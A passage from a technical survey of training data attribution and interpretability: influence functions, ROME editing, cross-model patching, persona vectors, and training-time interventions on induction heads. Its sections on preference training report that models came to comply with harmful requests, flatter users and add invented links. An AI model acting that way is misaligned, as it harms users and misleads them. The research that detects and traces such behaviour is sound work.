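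They predict the new distribution by training several models and applying the unrolled estimate to each. For a small network trained on data about concrete, the predicted models were closer to the retrained models than the original models were. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging perfect predictions for single runs would also give the average effect.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, unrolling approaches the influence function as training gets longer, even if the loss isn't convex. The unrolling rule suggests why. Suppose that the weights have settled, so that H and the gradient hardly change. An example appears in a fraction b/n of the batches, so each step adds (η/n)∇L(z) to r on average and subtracts ηHr. The two balance when

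r = (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

which is the influence function's prediction for removing z. This helps to explain why influence functions can work on networks that don't meet the original assumptions. But the balance depends on the example coming up again and again, and large language models often see a document only once.

### Scores in language-model pretraining

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse et al., 2026) reports the LDS for pretraining four language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion weights, measured using 256 subsets and 500 test passages.

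| Method | What it uses | LDS across the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TF-IDF | shared words, with rare ones counting more | 0.08–0.10 |
| GTE | text embeddings from a separate model | 0.10–0.13 |
| LoGRA | compressed gradients | 0.11–0.13 |
| AirRep (three smaller models) | embeddings trained for attribution | 0.14–0.16 |
| STRIDE | simulated effects of training on subsets | 0.16–0.18 |

STRIDE leaves the model frozen and learns a small correction to its logits for each of many random subsets of the training data. Each correction depends on the model's activations and is trained to improve predictions on its subset. The method then measures how each correction affects the model's predictions on a test passage, and looks for a small set of training examples that would explain the pattern of effects.

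Even the best score, a rank correlation of 0.18, is low and accounts for about 3% of the variance in the rankings. Some of the remaining variance may come from randomness in retraining that no method could predict. Still, the gradient method barely beat general-purpose text embeddings, which use no information about the model.

### Attribution or text similarity?

Computing the LDS requires hundreds of training runs, so *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether attribution scores are useful for practical tasks. No method was best on every task.

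One experiment compared ways of choosing pretraining data for a model with a billion weights. At the later of two stages, average accuracy was 49.8% with random data and 50.3% with data chosen by gradient similarity. BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, also gave 50.3%, with one-eleventh of the compute. Data chosen by a classifier that rates how educational a text is gave 50.6%.

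A second task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 harmless ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, comparing final-layer activations gave an average precision of 0.99. But when the harmless data included polite refusals of unsafe requests, this fell to 0.59, and the score of LESS, a gradient method, fell from 0.63 to 0.37. The score of Wildguard, a classifier built to detect unsafe text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. The attribution methods were evidently matching the topic or style of the examples more than what a model would learn from the responses.

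Gradient methods did better at finding the documents behind a fact. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, to make shared words less of a clue. In Pythia-1B, LESS ranked 50% of the relevant documents in its top 50, compared with 38% for activation similarity and 31% for BM25. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, activation similarity and the best gradient method tied at 63%.

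Earlier benchmarks gave conflicting results on whether BM25 beats gradient methods at this task. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that those benchmarks differed in many ways at once. The researchers instead fine-tuned a model on invented facts and varied one property of the data at a time. BM25 did well throughout because the invented names and attributes appeared in both the questions and the supporting documents. When the number of documents stating each fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of supporting documents that TRAK found fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's share fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the questions reduced TRAK's score to almost zero.

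When 50 documents state the same fact, removing one of them should make almost no difference. A method may therefore estimate each document's own effect correctly and still score low, because the test measures whether the method identifies the documents that state the fact.

Yu and colleagues found another cause in the loss. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the usual loss, −log p, contains a factor of 1 − p. A token that the model already predicts with probability 0.99 therefore counts for a hundredth of what it otherwise would, even if it states the fact in question. Yu and colleagues removed this factor by using the loss −log(p/(1 − p)), and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, this raised the share of those documents that a simple gradient method found from 0.01 to 1.00.

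The new loss departs from the derivative that influence functions are meant to estimate, so its success at finding documents isn't enough to show that it predicts the effect of removing them. Yu and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the top-ranked documents from another dataset and retraining. Removing the documents ranked highest by TRAK lowered factual accuracy by 8% with the original loss and 40% with the new one. For EK-FAC, the drop was 30% originally and 46% with both changes.

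### Disagreement between methods

Methods can do equally well on a benchmark and still give different results. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared the rankings produced by 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Methods based on the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately. Methods based on different kinds agreed little, and agreement depended on the task but hardly on the model.

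Low agreement between two methods limits how accurate they can both be. If two rankings each had a correlation of 0.9 with the true effects, their correlation with each other would be at least 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62. When two methods agree much less than that, at least one of them predicts the effects of retraining poorly, but the comparison doesn't show which one.

Attribution scores can also agree with retraining without reflecting what the model learned. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports that TRAK gives informative scores on small image classifiers with random weights. An untrained network already produces similar gradients for similar images, and similar images tend to affect each other in training. As with circuit discovery, the method should therefore do better on the trained model than on an untrained copy.

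### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting influential examples

Suppressing selected tokens during training can reduce a bad behaviour much more than deleting the documents behind it, which is probably what a developer would want to do. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers used EK-FAC to rank documents by their influence on toxic output in a model with 160 million weights. Deleting the top 10% reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had mixed the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and a few unusual tokens in harmless text. Suppressing selected tokens cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

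In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of changing the same influential training examples. They fine-tuned four open models with one to seven billion parameters and measured how often each declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to pick the 2.5% of examples predicted to encourage this behaviour most and the 2.5% predicted to discourage it most. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or rewrote their responses while keeping the instructions, and retrained each time from the same starting model with the data in the same order.

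Deleting and upweighting training examples had weak, unstable effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction, and trying other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either. This tests influence functions more directly than the benchmarks do, since the formula describes the effect of changing an example's weight. But the failure could be because EK-FAC picked the wrong examples, because the changes were too large for a linear estimate, or because the formula used the probability of certain responses, which may not track how often the model declines. Exact influences from MAGIC would help show whether EK-FAC's choice of examples was the problem.

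Rewriting the responses to decline made the models decline more often, and rewriting them to answer regardless made the models decline less. The effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples. Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores can identify good examples to intervene on even when reweighting fails. They also note that rewriting doesn't test the formula's prediction, because it changes what the models learn from the example. The original responses may have contributed little to the behaviour, and the chosen instructions may resemble the test questions closely enough that the new responses affect how the models answer them.

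## Whether activations predict what an update will do

An activation intervention leaves a network's weights fixed, so using one to find where the network processes some information does not by itself show where to edit the weights or what kind of training data produced that processing. Researchers often draw such conclusions anyway. A well-known test of whether the location shows where to edit concerns factual recall.

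### Locating a fact and editing it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used causal tracing to look for facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model.

Causal tracing is denoising in which the corrupted run has random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's name. For example, adding noise to "Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown" makes "Seattle" much less likely. The researchers then restored some of the clean activations and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

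Noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 statements. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring ten neighbouring MLPs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention there recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve a subject's properties as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

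They tested this with a weight edit called ROME (rank-one model editing). ROME treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a memory that turns a key, which identifies the subject, into a value, which holds its properties. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researcher first records the key k\*, the average input to W at the end of the subject's name. Gradient descent then finds a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output. The new weights are

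Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*),

where C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. This gives Ŵk\* = v\* exactly, while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

Suppose that W is (2, 5), k\* is (1, 0), and C is the identity matrix. The output for k\* is 2, and we want 7. The formula gives Ŵ = (7, 5). The key (0, 1) still produces 5, but the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with k\*, now produces 8.2 instead of 5.2. An edit can therefore also change the outputs for similar subjects.

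ROME finds an activation intervention and writes it into the weights, so that it takes effect whenever the key appears. In 7,500 edits of GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one essentially every time, and 96.4% of the time on paraphrased prompts. On prompts about related subjects, whose answers shouldn't change, the correct answer was more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best at layer 18, close to where the tracing effects were largest. Meng and colleagues took this match as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

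### Tracing effects and edit success

The agreement was between averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked whether it holds for individual facts. If tracing shows where a model stores a particular fact, editing that fact should work better at layers with a large tracing effect.

They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly, and applied ROME to each at nine layers. They measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. The tracing effect was the largest share of the lost probability that they recovered by restoring five neighbouring MLPs at one token.

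The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

The result is less decisive than these percentages suggest. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects mostly the last layer's failure, and tracing had little variation left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also measured success on paraphrased prompts, where the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance. Tracing raised that to just 30.3%, so a ceiling on success can't fully explain why tracing added so little.

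Inserting a false fact might also have been the wrong test, since knowing where a fact is stored might help more with erasing or strengthening it. Hase and colleagues tried five kinds of edit, each with four editing methods. The last column gives the most that tracing added to the variance explained by layer alone, in percentage points.

| Edit | Goal | Added by tracing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error injection | make a false answer likely | 0.2 |
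| Tracing reversal | bring back the answer given under noise | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | make the right answer unlikely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | make the right answer more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | make the right answer likely despite noise | 3.2 |

Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which copies the tracing experiment by using a noised prompt and has little practical use. Hase and colleagues also considered whether the facts were spread over so many layers that any edit would affect part of them. They repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and the result hardly changed. It also did not change when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them.

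Their remaining explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose that layer 16 adds 4 to the logit difference between Seattle and Paris, and layer 6 adds nothing. Tracing would correctly identify layer 16. But an edit that makes layer 6 contribute −10 changes the total from 4 to −6, and the model answers "Paris". The edit shows that layer 6 *can* control the answer, but not that it normally does. This fits the earlier finding that patching a direction can work in an MLP that the model doesn't normally use for the task. It also fits Meng and colleagues' own conjecture that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact.

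Causal tracing helped to identify the last token of the subject as the place to edit, and Hase and colleagues don't conclude that it is useless. They tested only short factual prompts on models with at most six billion weights, so their results may not extend to other kinds of knowledge or to larger models.

Some later work still used tracing to choose a layer. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) ran it on a two-layer model, found a larger effect in the first MLP and edited there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) instead applied ROME at different layers of Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, and measured the success of each edit. That takes more work, but it seems safer given Hase and colleagues' results.

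### Patching between two models

When an update has already happened, researchers can compare the network before and after it. Cross-model patching runs both networks on the same input and copies an activation from one to the other:

Y(x; do(h = h(x; θ_tuned)), θ_base).

Cross-model patching uses one input and two sets of weights, unlike ordinary activation patching, which uses two inputs and one set of weights. It makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version because fine-tuning usually changes the weights so little that a direction keeps its meaning. Models trained from different seeds generally don't share directions.

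Suppose the base model computes a = x and outputs 2a, so its output at x = 1 is 2. Three different updates could each raise the output to 6.

| Tuned model | Base model given the tuned a | Tuned model given the base a |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a = 3x, output 2a | 6 | 2 |
| a = x, output 6a | 2 | 6 |
| a = 2x, output 3a | 4 | 3 |

In the first row, the whole effect of the update passes through a, and the base model could already use the new value. In the second, the update changed only how later layers use a. In the third, it changed both a and how later layers use it. The three tuned models give the same output for every x, so one can distinguish them only by intervening on their activations.

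Nikhil Prakash and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 to study how language models track which object is in which box. They found that a base model and its fine-tuned versions use the same circuit, and that the fine-tuned versions perform better mainly because they handle information about the correct object's position better. This shows where in the model the improvement acts, but not which training examples caused it, since many datasets could strengthen the same components.

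In a 2024 study of verbatim memorisation, Jing Huang and colleagues dealt with that problem by controlling the training data. They continued training language models with and without inserted passages, then exchanged activations between the models. They found that memorised text depended on internal states spread across the model, and on general language ability as well as anything specific to the passage. The researchers knew which data caused the difference because they had run the training both ways. Patching showed only how that difference worked inside the model.

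The training method also affects how easily activations reveal an update. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares 19 models that researchers deliberately gave an unusual behaviour. One test used the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations directly into token scores. Words related to the behaviour appeared more readily in its output for models trained on pairs of better and worse responses than for models trained to imitate examples. Failing to find a behaviour in the activations is therefore only weak evidence that training didn't instil it.

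### Predicting a trait from fine-tuning data

Activations can also help to predict the effect of an update that hasn't happened yet. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues built steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. Before fine-tuning, they ran the original model on each training prompt x, once with the response y in the dataset and once with the response y′ that the model itself would give. They then computed

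projection difference = average of (h(x, y) − h(x, y′)) · v/‖v‖,

where h is the average activation over the response and v is the trait's vector. Subtracting the model's own response matters because some prompts call for the trait anyway. If the training responses have an average projection of 4 and the model's own have 3.8, training on them should change little, even though 4 may be high compared with other data.

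To test the hypothesis that a dataset with a large projection difference will strengthen the trait, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on a range of datasets and measured the traits afterwards. The projection differences correlated strongly with the results. This is evidence about updates because every point in the comparison is a training run. But they had built many of the datasets to differ strongly in these traits, which makes a high correlation easier to get than among ordinary datasets. The researcher also has to name a trait before looking for it. *Where do LLM values come from* notes the same limitation in another method that predicts unintended behaviours from data.

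### From harmful compliance to preference pairs

The interpretability company Goodfire extended this approach to arbitrary behaviours and to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* starts from an unintended change in the open model OLMo 2 7B. After preference training, the model complied with certain harmful requests it had previously refused, if they came with a formatting instruction such as a 50-word limit.

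The researchers ran both models' responses to 150 such requests through the earlier model and averaged the difference in activations to get one vector for the new behaviour. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they computed the difference between the activations for the chosen and rejected responses. They then ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the behaviour vector. In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

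The ranking was a hypothesis about which pairs taught the behaviour, and Goodfire tested it by removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating the preference training from the same checkpoint. Harmful responses to 120 new prompts fell by 63%, and results on tests of mathematics, instruction following and excessive refusal did not get worse. Harmful responses fell less when the researchers chose pairs at random, with a gradient method or with a language model that rated toxicity, although the last two methods did better than the ranking when the researchers removed the fewest pairs.

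Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on the top pairs, instead of removing them, reduced harmful responses by 78%. This measures what the pairs had contributed less directly, because the swapped pairs also teach the model to refuse. The 63% reduction from removing the pairs is better evidence of their contribution, but it is the combined effect of 30,000 pairs and doesn't confirm the effect of any one of them.

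### Predictions made before preference training

In that study, the researchers had already seen the behaviour they wanted to explain. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, another Goodfire study, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the effects of preference training in advance. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs made for the Olmo 3 models.

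1. Before preference training, run the model on the chosen and rejected responses and record which sparse autoencoder features are active.
2. Group features that tend to be active together, and group the pairs by subject.
3. Within each group of pairs, predict that training will strengthen the features that are more active on the chosen responses.
4. Train the model, let the old and new versions answer prompts from Dolci, and compare the features in their answers.

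The predicted and actual changes had an R² of 0.9. A second version, which made separate predictions for different kinds of prompt, reached 0.58.

The 0.9 is less surprising than it sounds, because preference training directly rewards whatever distinguishes the chosen responses, and Bhalla and colleagues measured the result with the same features and on prompts from the same dataset. It also doesn't show that activations were necessary, since counting bold text in the chosen and rejected responses would probably also predict a rise in bold text. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, an article about the study, argues that a language model reading the data has to guess what another model will learn, whereas features allow a direct measurement. Testing that claim would require comparing the two methods on the same predictions.

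Tests that don't use the features are more convincing. The features suggested that training on Dolci would weaken refusals, and on standard benchmarks the trained model did comply with more harmful requests. The same thing happened in two Olmo models and a larger Llama. Few people would have thought to test some of the prompt-specific predictions, such as that the model would more often flatter users who ask pseudo-profound physics questions and add invented links to answers on sensitive topics. Both behaviors increased after training.

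Predicting that a behaviour will increase is easier than identifying the data responsible. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four of the prompt-specific behaviours by changing the data or the training. The best attempt reduced each of them on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the invented links. Questionable fan fiction still increased after they filtered out examples of it. They later found many more examples in the earlier fine-tuning data, so the preference pairs may have strengthened something the model had already learned.

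Work like this depends on access that most developers don't give. Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops Olmo, says it publishes the individual chosen and rejected responses as well as intermediate checkpoints. Without these, outsiders could still study the finished model's activations, but they couldn't repeat the training with different response pairs.

### When removing the flagged data changes little

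In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested seven behaviours that appear when Olmo 3 7B is trained to act as an assistant. They used a reduced training set of 25,000 examples and ranked the examples for each behaviour with probes, differences in activations, EK-FAC influence scores and a language model given the text. They then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained.

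For most behaviours, removing the top-ranked examples worked no better than removing random ones. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% for that behaviour didn't make the model use such phrases less. When Rosser and Lee deleted the bold formatting from all the training data, the model used bold text as often as before.

The ranking methods did work in a separate test, in which Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. A model trained on the mixture behaved badly in 18.7% of its answers to unrelated questions. Removing the 6,000 examples that a probe ranked highest cut this to 2.7%, compared with 13.9% for random removal. Filtering with the language-model judge cut it to zero.

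Their explanation for the difference is that the model had already learned most of the seven behaviours as part of an assistant's character, and almost any assistant data brings that character out. Training only on coding problems produced most of the behaviours too. The main exception was refusal, which didn't increase with coding data alone. Removing the flagged examples reduced it, and adding flagged examples to the coding data brought it back. This may be why Goodfire's filtering worked so well, since complying with harmful requests is the opposite of refusing them.

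Rosser and Lee trained only a small set of added weights on 1% of the original data, so filtering might work better in a full training run. Their results still show that an activation method can find examples that display a behaviour but miss the ones the behaviour depends on.

### Unprompted replies in Russian

Early training checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and Anthropic used activations to investigate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined these replies with a natural language autoencoder. One part describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description.

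In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. References to Russian appeared in the descriptions before the word "vodka" in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the word was not the cue. In five conversations, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

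None of this showed where the habit came from. The researchers guessed that the fine-tuning data contained prompts translated into English but paired with responses left in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for slight signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the data and found such pairs.

The swap from vodka to champagne supports the reading of the activations. The search is good evidence for the guess about the data, because the guess was specific and the pairs show exactly the faulty behaviour. It is also more trustworthy than the descriptions, which often contain false details. But finding the pairs doesn't show how much of the language switching they caused. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no training run without them. A run from the same starting checkpoint, with correctly matched pairs in their place, would measure their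 effect.

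## Intervening while the network learns

Ablating a component of a trained network shows whether the network needs it now, but not whether the network needed it to learn. A component might help early in training and later become redundant. The trained network might also depend on a component whose function another would have performed if the first had never formed.

To test a component's role in learning, researchers have to intervene during training and examine the resulting network. An ablation after training measures Y(x; do(h = h′), θ(D)), with the weights fixed. If researchers hold h at h′ throughout training, the altered activation affects every update, so the final weights differ too.

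### Class-selective neurons

Image classifiers often have neurons, even in their early and middle layers, that respond mostly to one class. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, measure this with the index

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A neuron with averages of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.8.

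Earlier experiments suggested that networks have little use for such neurons. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues ablated them in trained networks, with little effect on overall accuracy. In 2020 Matthew Leavitt and Morcos intervened on training instead, by adding a term to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α · (average selectivity).

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Leavitt and Morcos could greatly reduce selectivity with little loss of accuracy, and they concluded that selectivity is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

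That doesn't explain why networks develop selective neurons at all. Leavitt and Morcos kept the penalty constant through training in nearly all their experiments, so they couldn't tell whether selectivity matters more at some stages than at others. Ranadive and colleagues varied when they applied the penalty in ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the data). It then fell within three to five epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last layers.

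Networks trained with the penalty from the start were significantly less accurate than networks trained without it. Applying the penalty only from epoch 5 made little difference. Selective neurons in the early and middle layers of a trained network therefore seem to be left over from the first few epochs, when they were useful. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the network is nearly linear at that stage, so later layers can use the early layers' selective responses as a crude shortcut to the answer.

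Ablations at different epochs give weaker support. Removing the most selective neurons did more relative damage early in training than later, most clearly in two of the three groups of early and middle layers. But removing random neurons from those layers did even more damage at every epoch.

The penalty also changes the gradients that reach other neurons, and early training is sensitive to many kinds of disturbance. In 2018, for example, Achille and colleagues found that blurring the training images early on permanently impaired a network. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from the disturbance rather than the missing selectivity. Ranadive and colleagues say they don't know how early selectivity helps. Their result also differs from that of Leavitt and Morcos, who used networks no larger than ResNet-18 and a smaller set of images.

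### Suppressing syntactic attention

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, ran a similar experiment on language. They trained BERT, a masked language model, which learns to predict hidden words in a text. Some of its attention heads learn to specialise in grammatical relations. For instance, when the model predicts "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may attend to the verb "builds" and another to the adjective "ugly".

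In ordinary training, this syntactic attention appeared abruptly, during a steep drop in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the model improved abruptly on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. This order suggests that syntactic attention leads to grammatical ability, but something else could have produced both. Among models trained from different random seeds, those with more syntactic attention were not better at grammar.

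To test the connection, Chen and colleagues changed the loss to

L = L_MLM + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where L_MLM is the usual loss for predicting hidden words. The sum runs over pairs of grammatically related words, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention, and a negative λ promotes it.

| Change to training | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Suppress throughout | no abrupt gain on BLiMP; worse word prediction in the long run |
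| Promote throughout | better word prediction early on, worse later |
| Suppress for the first 3,000 steps only | better than ordinary training at 100,000 steps, but no significant advantage after longer training |
| Suppress until after about step 6,000 | worse performance, and syntactic attention remains blocked long after the penalty ends |

The first row is good evidence that this model needs syntactic attention to become good at grammar. But it doesn't separate learning from use, because a model trained this way also lacks syntactic attention when it is tested. The penalty may also do more than remove a specialised pattern, since it discourages any head from moving information directly between related words.

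The last two rows are more informative about learning, because the penalty ends long before the test. The model can do without syntactic attention for the first 3,000 steps, and even benefits from its absence for a while. Chen and colleagues attribute this to competition between strategies. When syntactic attention is suppressed, the loss has a separate, early drop at around step 6,000, which suggests that the model has found another useful strategy. A short delay gives that strategy time to develop, but after a longer one the model seems to have settled into it and no longer acquires syntactic attention properly. Ablating the finished model could not have revealed these effects, because they depend on when syntactic attention forms.

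### How induction heads work

Induction heads, mentioned earlier as part of the indirect-object circuit, continue repeated patterns. If a text has contained "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" occurs again, they raise the probability of "Dursley". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a mechanism that needs heads in two layers:

1. At each token, a previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about the preceding token. The position of "Dursley" then also records that "Mrs" came before it.
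2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head searches for a position that records "Mrs" as the preceding token. It finds "Dursley", attends to it and raises its logit.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never occurred in training. It can also lead models to predict the wrong token. As the heads formed, models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage where "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

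Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. This gap grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a narrow window between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window. Neither change occurred in one-layer models, which lack the earlier layer that gives induction heads information about the previous token.

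To go beyond the coincidence, they altered the architecture so that a single layer was enough. A head decides where to attend by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one. In the "smeared key" design, the key at position j becomes

σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁,

where training sets α separately for each head and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. At σ(α) = 0.5, the key for "Dursley" is half its own and half that of "Mrs", so the query at the next "Mrs" can match it directly. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

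*Understanding AI from the Inside* contrasts this experiment, which affects how the circuit forms, with ablating a finished head. The experiment acts on more than induction heads, since it gives every head access to the previous token and some may use it in other ways. Olsson and colleagues rate the experiment as medium-strength evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones.

### Clamping activations throughout training

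In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied why induction heads appear so suddenly. They trained a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Each training sequence shows two images of handwritten characters with their labels, then a new image to label. The labels change at random from sequence to sequence, so the model can only find the right one by matching the new image to an earlier one. For a long time the model picked one of the two labels in the sequence and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose quickly to 99.99%.

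The finished model had several induction heads. Ablating the strongest lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, which shows that the heads were redundant but doesn't explain why the model developed so many. Singh and colleagues therefore trained new copies with only one active head in the second layer. The model learned the task whichever head they kept, but more slowly. The extra heads speed up learning even though the task doesn't require them.

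To explain the suddenness, Singh and colleagues start from a toy model that must learn three vectors from their product. Single numbers show the same effect. Let the output be abc and the target 1, and start all three factors at 0.1. With squared-error loss, a grows at the rate

da/dt = bc(1 − abc),

which is tiny at first because b and c are both small. The same holds for the other two factors. The table shows how long the output takes to rise when some factors have their final value, 1, from the beginning.

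| Factors fixed at 1 | Time for the output to reach 0.125 | Further time to reach 0.73 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| c | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| b and c | 0.03 | 1.2 |

When nothing is fixed, the output hardly changes for most of the training run and then rises quickly. Fixing two of the three factors removes the delay, and the third improves smoothly from the start. A sudden change in behaviour can therefore come from parts that would each develop smoothly if the others were already in place.

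Singh and colleagues apply this idea to the transformer by *clamping*. Throughout training, they overwrite part of the computation with what a perfect circuit would produce, and let gradient descent train the rest. They clamp activations because copying in trained weights is unreliable. A model given the first layer of a model with a different seed learned much more slowly than one given a first layer from the same seed, probably because models with different seeds store the information along different directions.

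| Clamped throughout training | Still to be learned | Course of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | everything | plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| attention to the previous token | everything else | much the same |
| the whole previous-token step | matching, label copying | a sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| label copying | previous-token step, matching | short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
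| previous-token step and matching | label copying | smooth decline |
| previous-token step and label copying | matching | nearly smooth decline |

The results suggest that the sudden transition happens because three sub-circuits develop together: one copies information from the previous token, one matches the current image to an earlier one, and one copies the matched label to the output. Earlier explanations focused on the first two and treated label copying as easy.

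Experiments that changed the training data support this division. Singh and colleagues found that adding image classes slowed the learning of matching but not of label copying, while adding labels slowed only label copying. Either change delayed the transition in the full model. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) find that, for a minimal version of the task and a modified transformer, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

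Clamping during training gives a different result from ablating or repairing saved checkpoints. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from an ordinary run, gave each one perfect matching for a single test, and measured the loss. In this test label copying seemed to appear suddenly, as it does in an ordinary run, where the model gains little from copying labels until it can find the right one. Clamping removes that dependence, so label copying develops smoothly.

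A clamped run therefore doesn't show what happened in the ordinary run. Clamping can also make the task easier. For example, when Singh and colleagues clamp the previous-token step, they keep its output separate from the other information in the residual stream, whereas an ordinary model would have to separate the two itself. Supplying a correct part can even hinder learning. Forcing one first-layer head to attend to the previous token made little difference, but forcing all eight slowed learning severely, probably because some of them normally help with copying labels.

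### Tracing a head back to its training data

Clamping requires a detailed account of the circuit, and in these experiments it also relied on synthetic data. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, start instead from ordinary text and ask which training examples help a particular head to form. They use the influence function from the section on estimating the effect of training data, but include only the weights of one head:

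I(z) = −∇ₕ f(θ)ᵀ Ĥₕ⁻¹ ∇ₕ L(z; θ).

The subscript h restricts each gradient to the head's own weights, and Ĥₕ is the EK-FAC approximation of the curvature for those weights. For an induction head, f measures how much the head raises the logit of the correct continuation in repeated random sequences. A positive score predicts that giving example z more weight will strengthen this behaviour.

Chen, Luo and Pan scored about a million training sequences from the period when the induction head forms in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights. The highest-scoring sequences were full of repetition, such as XML files, LaTeX, database rows and meaningless repeated strings. This makes sense for a head that continues repeated patterns, but the formula leaves out any effect an example has through other components, such as the previous-token head that the induction head relies on.

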